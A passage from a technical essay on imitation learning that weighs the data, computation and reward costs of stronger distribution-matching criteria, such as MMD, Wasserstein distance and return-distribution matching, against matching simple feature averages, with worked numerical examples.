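For a kernel with $\kappa(x,x)=1$, the total variation distance is at least half the MMD, so a clearly nonzero MMD estimate is solid evidence of a mismatch. But an estimate near zero is weak evidence of a match unless the sample is large relative to the dimension.

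### Demonstrations, computation, access and reward

These rates are the price in demonstrations, and the price is higher for criteria about tails.

Stronger matching also takes more computation, which can grow with the amount of data. With 1,000 samples from each distribution, Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues' linear program for estimating a Wasserstein distance needs constraints for about two million pairs of samples. MMD only requires adding up the kernel's values over those pairs. Choosing a policy is harder than measuring a distance. In Lazzati and Metelli's environments with 300 states, the program for RS-KT would have had around 760,000 variables.

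Access to a simulator, a known reward or, as with DAgger, an expert who answers queries can replace a great deal of data. Knowing the dynamics lowers Lazzati and Metelli's bound on the number of demonstrations by a factor of about $SAH^4/\varepsilon$. Without such access, the matching problem itself is larger. Swamy and colleagues note that off-policy Q-values have to capture both the environment's dynamics and the choices of any policy the learner might follow, so a class of Q-values can be far more complex than a class of rewards.

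Stronger matching can also reduce reward, as when matching a requested mix of languages lowered accuracy. In Lazzati and Metelli's three-step example, a policy that matches the expert's return distribution averages 0.5 less return than one that always takes the last reward. Better estimates wouldn't close this gap, because the matching criterion rules out the higher-return policy. Whether the lower return counts as a loss depends on whether the expert's predictability was worth having.

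### Which freedoms more data would remove

If the bad policy would still satisfy the objective with unlimited data of the kind the learner already gets, collecting more of that data is wasted effort.

Some problems disappear with more data. In the example where a chi-squared penalty helped, about 14% of datasets with 1,000 comparisons contained neither rare reply. With 10,000 comparisons, the chance of that is about two in a billion, so the penalty was needed only while data were scarce.

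Most of the freedoms in the opening table aren't like this. They come from the objective, so removing them requires changing it. Exact feature averages don't constrain an unlisted feature, and a perfectly measured accuracy doesn't determine which correct answers a model gives. A decision transformer that has learned the probabilities perfectly still imitates lucky gambles.

The junction that obedient drivers never reach differs from the previous cases because the expert has the missing information, but ordinary demonstrations never contain it. If the expert's drivers strayed to the junction even once in 10,000 runs, more recordings would eventually help.

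Error curves can help tell these situations apart. Errors that shrink like $n^{-1/2}$ should fall by a factor of 5.8 between 300 and 10,000 demonstrations. In Lazzati and Metelli's smallest environments, RS-BC's error fell by a factor of 4.4, while behavior cloning's barely changed. But a curve can also be flat when the objective isn't the problem. RS-BC's error was flat with 300 states, even though the theory guarantees that it eventually falls to a level set by the rounding.

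### When the weaker match is enough

Swamy and colleagues observe that a learner performs as well as the expert if it matches the expert on every function in a class that includes the expert's true objective. Matching anything more is wasted effort if only that objective matters. For example, a delivery company that pays for fuel by the liter cares about total use over thousands of trips. Matching average fuel use is enough for this purpose, and matching the distribution of fuel use across trips would take more work without lowering the bill.

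A stronger criterion can also make the result worse. With a memoryless expert and only 20 demonstrations, RS-BC had an error of 0.102, compared with 0.085 for behavior cloning.

The main difficulty is knowing whether the matched statistics capture the true objective. If a designer suspects they don't, it is often practical to add features before moving to a distance between whole distributions. For example, adding all 105 pairs to a list of 15 yes-or-no features would catch the learner that speeds in the rain. This would raise the number of runs needed to estimate every average to within 0.05 from about 1,280 to about 1,700. Those figures cover only estimation, and training a policy to match 120 averages at once may be harder. If the learner can't do everything the expert does, there may be no policy that matches them all.
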